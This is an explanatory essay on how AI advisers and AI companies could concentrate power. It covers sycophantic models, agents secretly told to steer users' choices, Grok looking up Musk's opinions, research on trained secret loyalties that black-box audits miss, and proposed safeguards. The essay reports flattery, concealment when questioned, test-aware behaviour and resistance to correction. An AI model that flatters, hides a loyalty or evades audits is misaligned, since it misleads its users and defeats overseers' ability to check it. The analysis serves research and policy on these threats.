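An AI adviser could be loyal and still tell its leader what he wants to hear. In Prendergast's model, employees do this because their superior rewards agreement. Developers partly train AI models on people's ratings of their answers, which can also reward agreement. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company partly blamed its use of users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training.

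AI could even make the problem worse, because a system given all of a leader's messages may predict his opinions better than any officer could. In the earlier fortress example, the officer gave his guess at his superior's view half the weight in his report. Suppose an AI system's guess misses by only 1 day instead of 5, and its own estimate of how long the fortress can hold is perfect. To match the superior's view as closely as possible, it should give its guess 94 per cent of the weight. If the fortress can hold for 10 days and the system guesses that she expects 20, it will report about 19.

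Unlike Prendergast's superior, developers can test a system on thousands of questions whose answers they know and reward it for being right. This remedy is less useful for advice on whether a particular plan will work, because nobody knows the answer beforehand. Models are also getting better at recognising tests and may behave differently outside them.

Asking a system whether it flatters may not help either. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviours for auditors to practise on. Some defer to the user's opinion and do not disclose this when asked directly. These cases are artificial, so they do not show how often ordinary models flatter people.

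An AI adviser could also steer its leader towards what someone else wants. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which experimenters secretly told AI agents to favour a particular option, and the people they were helping chose it 86 per cent of the time. How much the agents influenced these choices depends on how many people would have chosen it anyway. Still, a leader who replaced his advisers with AI could end up serving the interests of whoever had trained it.

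### Who controls the computers

A chief executive without staff would still need computers, electricity and permission to operate. Much of the computing power that AI companies use belongs to other firms, and a court could order those firms to stop supplying him. Losing that computing power would hurt his company. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, has suggested that an AI company with a hundredth of its current computing power would probably make less progress than it does today, even if all the world's most brilliant people worked there.

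Outsiders such as suppliers and regulators can only act on a secret loyalty if they know about it, and it is designed to stay hidden. They are also a much weaker check on a head of state, who may have legal power over the suppliers and can appoint the regulators. Forethought thinks a president could argue that military systems should obey him because he is commander-in-chief, which would sound reasonable in most countries. In a war or other emergency, perhaps few people would object.

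### What researchers know about hidden loyalties

In 2025 users noticed that xAI's model, Grok, sometimes looked up Elon Musk's opinions before it answered politically sensitive questions. According to *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, xAI said the behaviour was unintended and came from the model's knowledge of who had made it. If so, a model can start to favour its owner without anyone ordering it to. But looking up Musk's views is very different from working secretly for him, and users could see it happening.

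Researchers have also deliberately trained secret loyalties into AI models. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained openly available models to favour a particular person or group, but only in certain situations. Auditors could then question the models but not see how they worked inside. With the kind of access an outside auditor might realistically have, they couldn't tell these models from normal ones. Direct questioning never revealed the loyalty, even when the auditors knew roughly what kind to look for. Inspecting the training data worked better.

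These experiments used fairly small models and simple loyalties. Nobody has shown that a company could hide a loyalty in a leading model from its own engineers, or that such a model could pass the loyalty on to its successors.

Kwon, Lamerton and colleagues, in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (2026), are moderately hopeful. A secret loyalty has to benefit someone in particular, so auditors can test whether a model treats the likely candidates differently from other people. Auditors don't have this starting point when a model has developed unwanted goals by accident.

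A table in *AI Integrity* (2026) lists foreign states, terrorists, malicious insiders and misaligned AI systems as those who might tamper with a model. The insiders it describes act out of ideology or a grievance, or on behalf of a foreign power, and they risk prosecution. A chief executive does not fit this description well, because he can order the change himself and, as Forethought points out, inserting a secret loyalty may not be illegal.

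### Proposed safeguards and their weaknesses

Forethought's main proposals would make it harder for one person to control AI systems alone. One is to train the systems to obey the law and to refuse to help anyone insert secret loyalties. Systems used in a company should also refuse to help executives escape supervision by the board or shareholders. This rule might have mattered at OpenAI in 2023 if Altman had wanted AI systems to keep information from the directors. It would do little at a company whose founder holds most of the shareholder votes, because he would be supervising himself.

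The law is also unclear when it matters most, such as when a president and a supreme court each claim that the other is acting illegally. Forethought considers three ways to settle what a rule means and finds a danger in each. If the systems follow the intentions of whoever wrote the rule, that person gains too much power. If they defer to a committee, the committee could stage a coup. If they judge for themselves, they may accept a loophole nobody foresaw. A system that refuses orders it thinks are wrong may also resist people trying to correct a fault in it.

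Companies could publish the specifications that set out how their models should behave. Customers and journalists could then object if a specification put the chief executive above the law. But publication would not expose a secret loyalty, because a company that had given its model one would leave it out of the document.

Audits are meant to find what a specification omits. Lamerton and Roger's results suggest that auditors need to see the training data, not just talk to the model, and Forethought wants them to see the code as well. Companies have reason to refuse, because the data and code are valuable secrets. The leader the auditors are supposed to check may also decide how much they see. Pistillo and colleagues suggest testing the human reviewers too, by planting faults in the agents' work and counting how many get past both the software and the staff. American airports test their baggage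 screeners similarly, but no AI company has published such a test of its reviewers.

Sharing access to the best AI systems would keep one person from monopolizing them. Forethought proposes giving strategy tools to the public where possible, and otherwise to employees, auditors and members of all major parties. But systems that are good at hacking are also dangerous when many people can use them, so Forethought would give these first to the people who protect important computers. It would have several government bodies control military systems, without sharing them widely.

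It also recommends that armies buy AI from several companies so that no single developer could turn all of an army's weapons against the government. This is a form of counterbalancing and might have the same drawback, since weapons from rival developers might coordinate as poorly as Iran's army and Revolutionary Guards did. An army under pressure to win a war could be tempted to buy only from the best supplier.

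A determined leader could remove many of these safeguards on his way to power. Forethought replies that many people who would seize power if it were easy would not make a great effort to create the opportunity. This is plausible, but it is a guess about people who have never been in this position. Leaders could also use the danger as a pretext. A president who warned that AI executives were planning a coup could put his own allies in charge of their companies, much as earlier rulers invented plots to justify purges.
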